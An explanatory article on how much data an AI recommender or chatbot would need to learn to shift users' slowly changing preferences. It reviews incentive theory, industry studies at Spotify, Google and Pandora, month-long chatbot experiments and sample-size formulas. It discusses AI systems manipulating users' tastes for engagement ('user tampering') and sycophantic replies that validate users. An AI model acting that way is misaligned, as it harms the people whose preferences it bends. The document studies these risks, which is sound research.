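# How much data an AI system would need to learn to shift human preferences that change over weeks

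## The question: having a reason to change preferences and being able to learn how

Many AI systems learn from how their users react. A recommender system, which picks the videos, songs or posts that someone sees, learns from clicks and listening time. A chatbot can learn from ratings or from whether users come back. What people see and hear also changes their tastes, often over weeks, so a system trained on reactions can get better results either by serving the tastes people already have or by shifting people towards tastes that produce better reactions. Researchers have shown in theory that shifting tastes is sometimes the best policy, but they have given much less attention to how much data a system would need to learn to do so.

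Spotify's podcast recommendations are an example. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a hypothetical listener who searches for "podcast", gets some personal suggestions and tries a show that releases new episodes regularly. The app brings the show up again over the following weeks, and sixty days later the listener is still following it. If Spotify counted only first-day listening, it would credit the recommendation with one stream and miss the habit that followed. Counting all sixty days favours different shows, because the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Spotify built recommendations that took the later habit into account, and in one randomised test they raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users affected.

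Most people would be glad to have a podcast they like. But the same sequence, in which an action today slowly changes a person and the change brings a reward later, also applies to habits the person would rather not have.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for a click or the number of minutes someone listened. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In the Spotify case, the action is a recommendation and the observations include the listener's history. Logs don't directly record the listener's preference state, the changeable condition that determines how they will react to the next recommendation.

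The horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards. With a horizon of one step, training is myopic, and each action is rewarded only for the immediate reaction to it. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this as common industry practice, in which a company trains a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then shows whatever scores highest, even though the user may stay with the service for years. With a longer horizon, an action can also be credited for later rewards.

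Engineers often set the horizon through a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Maystre and colleagues note that two earlier recommenders built with reinforcement learning, one for news and one for a shopping feed, used factors of 0.4 and 0.9. A reward ten recommendations away keeps about 35% of its value at 0.9 and about 0.01% at 0.4. So a system built with reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimize for rewards weeks away.

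A learner also needs exploration. It cannot find out where an action leads unless someone or something has tried it, and trying it usually means passing up the action that currently looks best. The learner gives up little when the effect shows within a second, but when the effect takes twenty similar nudges in a month, it has to happen to try the whole sequence, or find it in old logs, before it has anything to learn from.

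### Incentive, side effect, exploitation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommender algorithms that maximise clicks learn to change users to make them more predictable. In his view, this leads to more extremism because people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that this could happen in principle and asked whether anyone had evidence that it was happening now. His question is hard to answer partly because "the algorithm changes what people want" can mean several things.

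It can mean that the training set-up contains an incentive, so that a change in people's preferences would raise the reward, whether or not any system has discovered this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, supplied the most useful vocabulary. They call such an incentive *present*. It is *hidden* from a learner that behaves as if it were absent, as one would normally expect of a short-sighted learner. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour at better than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. It is *pursued* only if the learner actually behaves that way. They warned that engineers can reveal a hidden incentive without noticing. In their simulations, adding an outer loop that copied the best-performing learners was enough to do this, even though the measure of performance stayed the same.

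The claim can also mean that preferences change as a side effect of short-sighted training, even though the system isn't rewarded for changing them. For example, according to the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), training chatbots on people's immediate judgements reinforces replies that feel supportive in the moment, often because they agree with the user or validate the user's framing. Companies rarely measure the longer-term outcomes, so a user's beliefs could change a lot over several days of such conversation without the change entering the training signal. A system needs no data about slow change to do this kind of harm, because each agreeable reply is rewarded immediately.

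In the strongest reading, exploitation, the system has learned which actions change preferences profitably and takes them because of the later profit. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of someone's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

One way to tell exploitation from a side effect is to ask what training would have produced if the change in people had not increased the system's reward. Suppose extreme political videos did not make viewers any more predictable. A recommender trained on clicks might well still show them, because they get clicks today. In that case, the audience's radicalisation is a real side effect rather than something the system exploited, and Russell's explanation of it is wrong.

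YouTube's engineers published a well-known recommender based on reinforcement learning in 2019, on the premise that recommendations change users over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they never isolated this effect as the source of their gains. They demonstrated a wider range of candidate videos and a 0.85% rise in watch time from a correction for showing several videos at once. The system could have achieved both without learning anything about how preferences form.

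### A model in which the reward function can change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave a general formal treatment of incentives to influence people's preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

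The 2024 model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states *s*, actions *a*, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state *s′*, and a single reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores every step from *s* to *s′*. The 2024 model replaces the single reward function with one for each value of a parameter θ. Each θ stands for a condition of the person, including their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state and next θ together, so an action can change the world, the person, or both.

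That is a broad notion of preference. Freitas-Groff would not count it as a change of preference if a recommender introduces someone to a new channel and they go on to watch its other videos. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes layers of preference, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values, which need not change at the same speed. But whether we call something a change of preference matters little for the learning problem, because a system has something to learn if an action today changes how a person reacts next month.

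A recommender trained on clicks adds up rewards as people give them, each by the standards the person holds at that moment. Over a horizon of H steps, the quantity it maximises is the sum, for t from 0 to H − 1, of

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ).

The problem comes from θ, because a policy can raise the sum either by choosing actions that suit the current θ or by changing θ to a value that gives higher scores.

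Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if the course of θ over time has a different probability distribution than it would under inaction. An incentive for influence exists if every optimal policy influences the person. The definition deliberately includes side effects of the best policy as well as changes that the extra reward depends on, so such an incentive alone does not establish exploitation.

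Their example of Bob shows how the horizon affects the system's incentive to change preferences. Bob begins with a strong dislike of conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The first time it shows him the content, he judges it by his original standards and the reward is −100. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the reward is +100 each time the system shows him more. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

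If inaction in that natural state counts as zero, a policy of constant influence over a horizon of H steps has a total reward of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), or 100 × (H − 2). The total is −100 for one step, zero for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. The system therefore does better to leave Bob alone when the horizon is one step and to influence him when it is three or more, although nothing about Bob or the content has changed.

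Longer horizons do not always favour influence. Clickbait is the better policy under a horizon of one step but not under longer ones, because disappointed users stop trusting the recommendations. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the benefit of influence wears off. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If real preference changes fade, a system's horizon could be too long, as well as too short, for it to benefit from influence.

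The general result, Theorem 1, covers a simplified world with finitely many states, no randomness and two possible reward functions, in which the change from the first to the second is permanent. It does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy will cause the change when the horizon is sufficiently long.

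The proof works because a one-off loss becomes negligible in a long average. A policy can reach the point of influence by the shortest route, accept any loss on the way, and from then on collect the higher average. Its lead over any policy that leaves the person unchanged eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps. Because the world is finite, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so a single horizon is long enough to beat all those that leave the person unchanged. For example, a change that loses 100 at first and then gains 1 per step comes out ahead after 100 steps.

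### From an optimal policy to a learned one

The margin in Theorem 1 can be arbitrarily small. With a long enough horizon, a gain of a thousandth of a click per week is enough to make influence optimal, but a learner might not be able to detect a gain that small. The theorem is about optimal policies and does not address how much data a learner would need to find one. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the person's reward functions and how they change are known. They add that in practice a system would have to learn them, and they leave open whether real recommenders have learned to exert harmful long-term influence.

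This is the difference between what Krueger and colleagues called revealed and pursued incentives. They noted that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or capacity, because the problem is too hard, or by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a similar list and add that training may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal. So the absence of manipulation in a deployed system is weak evidence that the incentive is absent, because the system may not have learned enough yet to pursue it.

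There are also two learning tasks here, and they need not require the same amount of data. Detection means establishing that a policy changes people's preferences, which at its simplest involves comparing two policies chosen in advance. Exploitation means finding, among a vast number of possible policies, one that increases the system's reward by changing preferences, and then following it. Toy experiments show that learning algorithms can do this when the simulated people are simple enough, but real people change slowly and their behaviour is noisy.

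This slowness and noise may protect people in practice. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, so noise and the larger gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any benefit. Engineers who have tried to learn slow effects report a similar difficulty. Maystre and colleagues write that at Spotify, large randomised tests often cannot distinguish the effects of even substantial, lasting changes to the recommendations from natural variation, and that a single recommendation has a far smaller effect. They compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

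*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Selecting replies purely by the predicted chance that the user would return days later raised predicted retention in simulated conversations by 0.78 percentage points. That distant outcome alone hardly distinguished one reply from another. Selecting replies by a mixture of 26 mostly faster signals, such as whether the user expressed appreciation, raised predicted retention by more than twice as much.

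The opposite view is that scale removes the protection, because noise in one person's behaviour averages out over many people and a large company has hundreds of millions of users. Russell wrote as though the process were already under way. A 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, holds that policies which exploit changes in preferences are "bound to arise" as the industry turns to long-term engagement. That argument is based on where the industry is heading, includes no estimate of the data required, and would persuade few people who share Freitas-Groff's doubts.

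Deployed systems are better evidence. Spotify's recommender learned effects that take months to unfold, despite the noise. Zhu and colleagues found in a live test that their trained chatbot significantly improved long-term retention. Engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, now reward recommendations partly for getting people to adopt uses beyond their established interests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains in engagement and retention from this approach. The Pinterest case comes close to deliberately changing preferences, though people may adopt a new use of the app as much because they discovered it as because what they want has changed.

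In all of these systems, however, people did much of the work. Spotify's team hypothesized that recommendations matter because they start habits with particular shows, and built the model around that idea. In their offline experiments, this cut the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. Both sides of the debate can use this result. It shows that a real company can have enough data to learn a slow effect once somebody has guessed how the effect works. It also gives an idea of how much more data a system may need if it has to discover the mechanism by itself, which is the situation Russell had in mind.

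## How fast preferences move, and how noisy the measurements are

How much data a system would need depends on how far and how quickly people's preferences move, and how much their reactions vary for other reasons. If someone's ratings of a chatbot jump by ten points from one day to the next, a drift of half a point a week is very hard to detect. Researchers have followed chatbot users for a month, and internet companies have tracked millions of people through changes in advertising for up to 21 months. These experiments give usable figures for the size and speed of slow changes. The figures for noise are less complete, and some have to be calculated indirectly.

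### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which joke, claim feelings and experiences, disclose things about themselves and show an interest in the user. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

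Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal representation of text to push its replies in some direction. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking and multiplied it by a number, λ, before adding it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. At λ = 1 the chatbot was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant got one of five values of λ for the whole month. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Steering also kept the chatbot's manner more stable than written instructions did when simulated users asked it to change, which matters because the experiment depends on people getting the same treatment for four weeks.

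After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The main comparison is between the two warm versions (λ above zero) and the two cold ones (λ below zero). After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or almost 7 points over the month. Slightly more than half of that came from people coming to like the cold chatbot more, so boredom with the friendly one can't fully explain the result.

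Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment. Every Friday, participants rated their "separation distress", or how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Averaged over the month, this distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by 1.92 points per week across all versions, and by a further 0.61 points per week for each unit of λ. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.70 points per week, and faster with warmer versions.

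The researchers interpret this as "liking" and "wanting" diverging, a pattern known from addiction research. If they are right, the reward for warmth would shrink over the month for a system trained on ratings of each conversation, but might grow for one trained on whether people come back.

The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal, though. The extra rise with warmer versions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045 after correction for multiple tests). Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so a steady weekly slope describes it poorly. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on this measure when averaged.

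A clearer result is that people who had used the warm versions were 5.83 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46), after adjusting for their answers before the study. This effect and most of the others peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off somewhat. A learner that tried only the extremes would therefore underestimate how much influence warmth can have.

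### How much people differ from one another

The statistical model that Kirk and colleagues used is a good way to think about noise. Leaving out the treatment terms, it describes the rating by person *i* in session *t* as

Yᵢₜ = average at time t + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢt + εᵢₜ.

u₀ᵢ is the person's lasting tendency to give high or low ratings, u₁ᵢ is how much faster or slower than average that person's ratings drift, and εᵢₜ is the effect of anything specific to the session, such as a dull topic or a bad night's sleep. The paper gives confidence intervals instead of the standard deviations of these terms, but the intervals allow some rough estimates.

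Over the whole month, the warm versions scored 7.40 points higher on engagingness than the cold ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.35 to 9.45. That interval implies a standard error of about 1.05 and, with roughly 796 people on each side, a standard deviation between people of about 1.05 × √(796/2), or 21 points. So a month with a very different chatbot moved average engagingness by about a third of a standard deviation. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 21 points for likeability and helpfulness, and about 28 points for separation distress, based on the comparison between emotional and political conversations.

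Slopes are harder to estimate. The decline of 0.17 points per session in the warm group was significant at p < 0.001, so its standard error must have been below about 0.05. This means the standard deviation of individual slopes was at most about 1.5 points per session, and some of that is error from fitting a line to twenty noisy ratings. The true spread could be far smaller, but even a standard deviation of 0.5 would be about three times the average slope, and many people's ratings in the warm group would have risen while the group's average fell.

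The individual results are consistent with this. Across all versions, liking rose over the month for roughly three in five people and fell for the rest. Nearly a quarter of participants liked the chatbot less while becoming sadder to finish talking to it, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that warm versions put one extra person in every 20 into this group. Sorting people by the sign of a slope is crude, because even tiny changes count as a rise or a fall. The researchers therefore also subtracted each person's liking slope from their wanting slope. The companionship conditions scored 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations higher on this measure, depending on the comparison. At the lower figure, a randomly chosen person from the companionship side would score higher than one from the other side only about 62% of the time.

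None of this measures εᵢₜ, the noise in a single session, because averaging over twenty sessions removes most of it. Anyone calculating how many people a study needs has to assume a value for εᵢₜ.

The participants were also unusually easy to track. The researchers paid them, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the last session, with no difference in retention between versions. Users who dislike a real product can leave, and the company then gets no ratings from them.

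### A month of ChatGPT, and whom people want to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about something personal with an AI or a human, which is closer to preference in the everyday sense. In two of their experiments, people had a single five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience with a chatbot or another participant. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Preferences can evidently change a lot in five minutes. Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study, partly because this might have been a passing effect of the most recent experience.

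In that study, conducted with OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Both effects are small by the usual standard, at 0.12 standard deviations.

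The average hides large differences between the groups:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People assigned to personal topics had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end as people assigned to non-personal topics (odds ratio 3.03, interval 2.09 to 4.38), after adjusting for their initial choice. Their odds of choosing a human were about half those of the non-personal group (0.56, interval 0.38 to 0.83).

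The open-ended group moved towards AI almost as far as the personal group, although only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Shi and colleagues' summary, that the shift happened only when conversations turned personal, is therefore too strong for the move towards AI. It is right for the move away from humans, where the fall in the open-ended group was not significantly larger than in the non-personal group. A little personal conversation may be enough to move people towards AI, or free choice of topic may have its own effect.

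Another reason for caution is that the personal and non-personal groups differed by 11 points at the start, which would rarely happen by chance in groups of about 330 people. The imbalance may have arisen because the researchers kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after the rest dropped out or didn't use ChatGPT enough. Adjusting for people's initial choice helps, but it can't correct for every way in which the remaining groups might differ.

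The published test statistics also show how many participants changed their answers. A net rise of 6.5 points with a t-statistic of 3.88 implies that the change in a person's answer, scored as +1, 0 or −1, had a standard deviation of about 0.52. About 28% of participants must therefore have given a different answer at the end, with roughly 17% starting to choose AI and 11% stopping. Some of them had presumably changed their minds and others were just inconsistent, but one answer at each end of the month isn't enough to tell which.

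### Slower changes at Google and Pandora

Internet companies can follow many more people for longer, though they seldom do. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, found that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Companies usually run a short test and extrapolate, because everyone consulted agreed that waiting for the long-term outcomes they care about would be infeasible.

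The best-known exception concerns ads on Google's search page. People who see many poor ads gradually stop looking at them ("ads blindness"), and people who see better ads become more willing to click ("ads sightedness"). Both are learned changes in how a person reacts to the same thing, so they are a good model for slow preference change, even if few people would say they have preferences about search ads.

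Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why the change is hard to measure. If Google shows one group more ads than another for three months, the groups will click at different rates from the first day because they see different pages. This immediate difference is usually much larger than the learned one, and it shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. The team found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

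The team solved this by showing both groups the same ads after the three months, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. This "post-period" gave reliable and repeatable results, but only after the experiment had ended. To follow the change as it happened, the team also picked a new group each day from people who otherwise saw the normal ads, and showed them the altered ads for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads and differed only in what they had seen before.

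With this method Google tracked ten changes to its ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. The average change after time *t* roughly followed

change(t) = U × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where U is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. One value of k fitted all ten cases reasonably well, although U differed in size and direction. The effects were large enough to matter commercially. Partly because of them, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

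Even Google had too little data to learn which ad changes have good long-term effects. A typical study lasted about three months and produced one data point, consisting of a change to the ads and its long-term effect. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the result as "extremely small data". They had plenty of users to detect the effect of any one change, but few examples to learn from. An AI system trying to find a profitable way to change preferences would face the same shortage unless it could try many policies at once.

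Experiments at Pandora, an internet radio service, suggest that some responses take much longer than three months to develop fully. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how many ads interrupted people's music. According to an abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), it covered almost 35 million listeners in nine groups, and the group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Pandora kept listeners in the same groups for 21 months. By then, listening was three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have shown.

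If the response followed Google's curve, a third of the effect after one month would mean half after about seven weeks and 95% after a little over seven months. The real process seems to have a longer tail. In another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months. A system's apparent influence will therefore depend on which behaviour its engineers measure.

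Pandora's listeners may not have changed what they wanted. People who have always disliked ads may take a long time to try another service. The Pandora figures are therefore evidence about changes in behaviour, and changing tastes are only one possible cause.

### Other things that look like a change of preference

Engagement can rise or fall over several weeks without any change in people's underlying tastes. The most obvious alternative explanation is novelty. People often use a new feature a lot because it is new, then lose interest. Engagement can also grow as people adopt an innovation, which *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), based on experiments at Microsoft, calls a "primacy effect". The falling appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot could be mostly novelty wearing off, and the rising appeal of the cold one could be people learning how to benefit from it.

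One way to separate these from a broader change is to check whether the effect carries over to other things. The chatbot experiment found some evidence that it does. People who had used the warm versions for a month expected to seek more companionship from AI in general, and were 4.93 points more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. The novelty of one chatbot wearing off is unlikely to produce either result.

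Mood also affects ratings. The noise from bad days unrelated to the chatbot averages out over enough people, but the effect of moods the chatbot itself causes does not. Kirk and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately before and after each conversation, and found that the warm versions lifted mood by 2.53 points more than the cold ones. The lift from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. Some of the decline in engagingness may therefore be a decline in how good the conversations made people feel, rather than a separate change in what they find engaging.

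Seasons affect everyone, so comparing randomly assigned groups over the same weeks removes most of the seasonal influence. Some remains when a treatment's effect depends on the season, as when extra ads bother people more during holiday shopping. Microsoft's method for estimating learned changes doesn't need Google's special groups, so it is far easier to use but more vulnerable to this problem. *Novelty and Primacy* reports that serious cases are rare in practice.

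People can also change how they use a rating scale. After a month with a very warm chatbot, someone might give 60 to a conversation they would have given 70 in the first week, because they now expect more. Kirk and colleagues' data count against the possibility that users of the warm chatbot became harsher in all their ratings. If they had, its helpfulness scores should also have fallen relative to those of the cold versions, but they did not do so significantly. People might still raise their standards for engagingness alone. A better test, based on Google's post-period, would be to compare both groups' ratings of the same chatbot at the end of the month.

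Asking people to choose between AI and a human avoids the numerical scale, but the answers still depend on how people interpret the question. When Shi and colleagues offered a conversation with an AI or another participant, between 63% and 76% of people initially chose the AI. In the ChatGPT study, where "human" could mean a friend or a therapist, only 25.4% chose AI at the start. The samples and answer options also differed, but the gap is several times larger than the effect of a month's use. Small changes in how people picture the human alternative could easily be mistaken for changes in preference.

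### Whether the changes last

There is much less evidence about how preferences return to where they were. This matters because a system has little time to gain reward from a change that fades quickly, as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where influence increases reward only for certain horizons.

Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which 1,506 other people talked to a chatbot in a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Their interest in AI companionship did not differ detectably between warm and cold chatbots (0.63 points, p = 0.476). Comparing this result with the one from twenty conversations cannot separate the effect of more exposure from the effect of less delay, because the people who had twenty conversations answered immediately after the last one, while the single-session group had been away from the chatbot for a month.

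The same doubt applies to Shi and colleagues' results. They found that five-minute conversations had a large effect, but they measured it immediately, and they took the last measurement in their 28-day study on day 28. Neither experiment followed people after a month of use to see how much of the change remained. Until someone does, we should read a shift of 6 or 12 points as the effect on people who are still using the system.

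Google's results are more encouraging for a system meant to produce lasting effects, since the learned difference persisted into the post-period, when both groups saw the same ads. Hohnhold and colleagues don't report how quickly it then disappeared. A natural guess for search ads is weeks or months, about as long as the learning took, though there is no strong reason to expect the two speeds to match, and habits in particular may form faster than they break.

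At the rate Kirk and colleagues measured, the warm chatbot's remaining advantage in engagingness would vanish after about 12 more sessions. If the change levels off instead, as Google's did, some advantage could remain indefinitely. Twenty sessions are too few to tell which would happen, and the long-term reward for being warm would be very different in the two cases.

### The measurements side by side

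Figures marked ≈ come from the rough calculations above, or from the same calculation applied to another interval. They could be off by a fair amount, especially the slopes.

| Measurement | Size of the change | Time scale | Spread and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness of warm over cold chatbots (Kirk and colleagues) | Advantage falls from 11 to 4 points out of 100 | 20 sessions in four weeks | Standard deviation between people ≈ 21 points; between individual slopes, at most ≈ 1.5 points per session |
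| Separation distress (Kirk and colleagues) | Up 1.92 points per week, plus 0.61 per unit of λ | Four weeks, with most of the rise in the last | Standard deviation between people ≈ 28 points |
| Interest in future AI companionship, warm against cold (Kirk and colleagues) | 5.83 points | After four weeks of use | Standard deviation ≈ 26 points after adjusting for initial answers |
| Choosing AI for personal issues, all users (Shi and colleagues) | 25.4% to 31.9% (0.12 standard deviations) | 28 days | ≈ 28% of people changed their answer, in one direction or the other |
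| Choosing AI, personal topics only (Shi and colleagues) | 31.6% to 43.2% | 28 days | Odds ratio against non-personal topics 3.03 (2.09 to 4.38) |
| Willingness to click on search ads (Hohnhold and colleagues) | Depends on the quality of the ads | Levels off exponentially; studies last about three months | Shifts in the immediate effect can hide the learned one |
| Listening in response to ads (Goli and colleagues) | Three times the one-month estimate | 21 months | Almost 35 million listeners in nine groups |
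| Listening and subscriptions in response to ads (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*) | Varies between users | Over a year for listening, under six months for subscriptions | More than seven million users |

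## How many people it takes to detect a slow change

If we know the size of a slow change and the noise around it, we can calculate how many people an experiment needs to detect it. The number ranges from under a hundred people per group to several million, depending mainly on what the experimenter measures. A small study can detect a drift in daily ratings, but an experiment on a million people can miss a slight change in the share who still use an app after a month. These calculations cover only the detection of a change.

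### Comparing two averages

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns n people to each of two policies and records one number per person, such as their average rating over a month. If these numbers have a standard deviation of s within each group, each group's average has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. The square root of that, s√(2/n), is the standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces.

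By convention, experimenters accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. To keep to this, they disregard any difference smaller than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of noticing a real effect of size d. This chance is the experiment's power. To reach 80%, the real effect has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so d must equal z₁ + z₂ = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

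n per group = 2(z₁ + z₂)² s²/d²,

or about 15.7 × (s/d)². Because the ratio is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

Kirk and colleagues found a 7.40-point gap in average ratings between warm and cold chatbots. With a standard deviation of 21 points, detecting a gap that large takes about 126 people per group. Their experiment had roughly 800 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 3 points.

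An experimenter can reduce the number of people needed by using what they already know about them. If past behaviour predicts half the variance in the outcome, subtracting the prediction halves the number. Splitting people unevenly increases it, as when a company cautiously tries a new policy on a small share of its users. Basagaña and Spiegelman (2022), in *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies*, calculate that a study with 10% of its participants in one group needs 2.7 times as many people in total as one with equal groups.

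### Comparing slopes

To detect a gradual change, the experimenter can fit a straight line to each person's ratings and compare the average slopes of the two groups. The fitted slopes differ from one another partly because people really do change at different rates and partly because the ratings are noisy. Their variance is

τ² + σ²/Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²,

where τ is the standard deviation of people's true slopes and σ is the noise in a single rating. The sum adds up the squared distance of each measurement time tⱼ from the average time t̄. This variance takes the place of s² in the formula for n.

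Take the difference in slope between Kirk and colleagues' warm and cold chatbots, 0.36 points per session, and assume that σ is 15 points and τ is 0.5 points per session. For twenty daily ratings, the sum of squares is 665, so the variance is 0.25 + 225/665, or about 0.59. The experiment therefore needs 15.7 × 0.59/0.36², or about 71 people per group. Changing the length of the study, with one rating per day, gives these numbers:

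| Ratings per person | Variance from real differences | Variance from noise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 360 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 71 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0 | 30 |

The first few weeks of measurement greatly improve the estimate of each person's rate of change, because the sum of squares grows with the cube of the number of days. After that, nearly all the variance comes from real differences between people, which further measurement can't reduce. By Basagaña and Spiegelman's general formula for this limit, a study with 20 people per group would never have more than a 62% chance of detecting this difference, however often it measured them.

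The timing of the measurements matters as well as their number. Collecting forty ratings within the same twenty days would reduce the requirement only to 51 people per group, while spreading them over forty days would reduce it to 35. Basagaña and Spiegelman point out that adding a third measurement halfway between two others doesn't improve the estimate of a slope. It does help to check that the change follows a straight line. If the change levels off, as it did for Google's search ads, a longer study will find a smaller average slope and gain less from its length than the table suggests.

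The values of 15 and 0.5 are guesses, but the standard deviation of the slopes Kirk and colleagues fitted is at most about 1.5 points per session, which limits how far wrong the answer can be. Using a variance of 1.5² instead of 0.59 raises the requirement to about 270 people per group.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, is unusual in reporting how much people's slopes varied. For ratings of closeness, the standard deviation of the slopes was about 0.35 per session, or 16% of the standard deviation of people's starting levels. For daily self-disclosure, the proportion was 14%. Similar proportions in Kirk and colleagues' data would mean a τ of about 3 points per session. That is well above the ceiling of 1.5, so the proportions can't carry over directly. Still, my guess of 0.5 is only about 2% of the spread between people in their experiment, so it is more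 likely to be too low than too high. I would therefore plan for 270 people per group rather than 71.

The formula also treats the noise in each rating as independent of the noise in the others. But a bad week at work could lower several ratings in a row and look like the start of a trend. Basagaña and Spiegelman find that when ratings close together in time are more alike than ratings further apart, a study can need more than three times as many participants.

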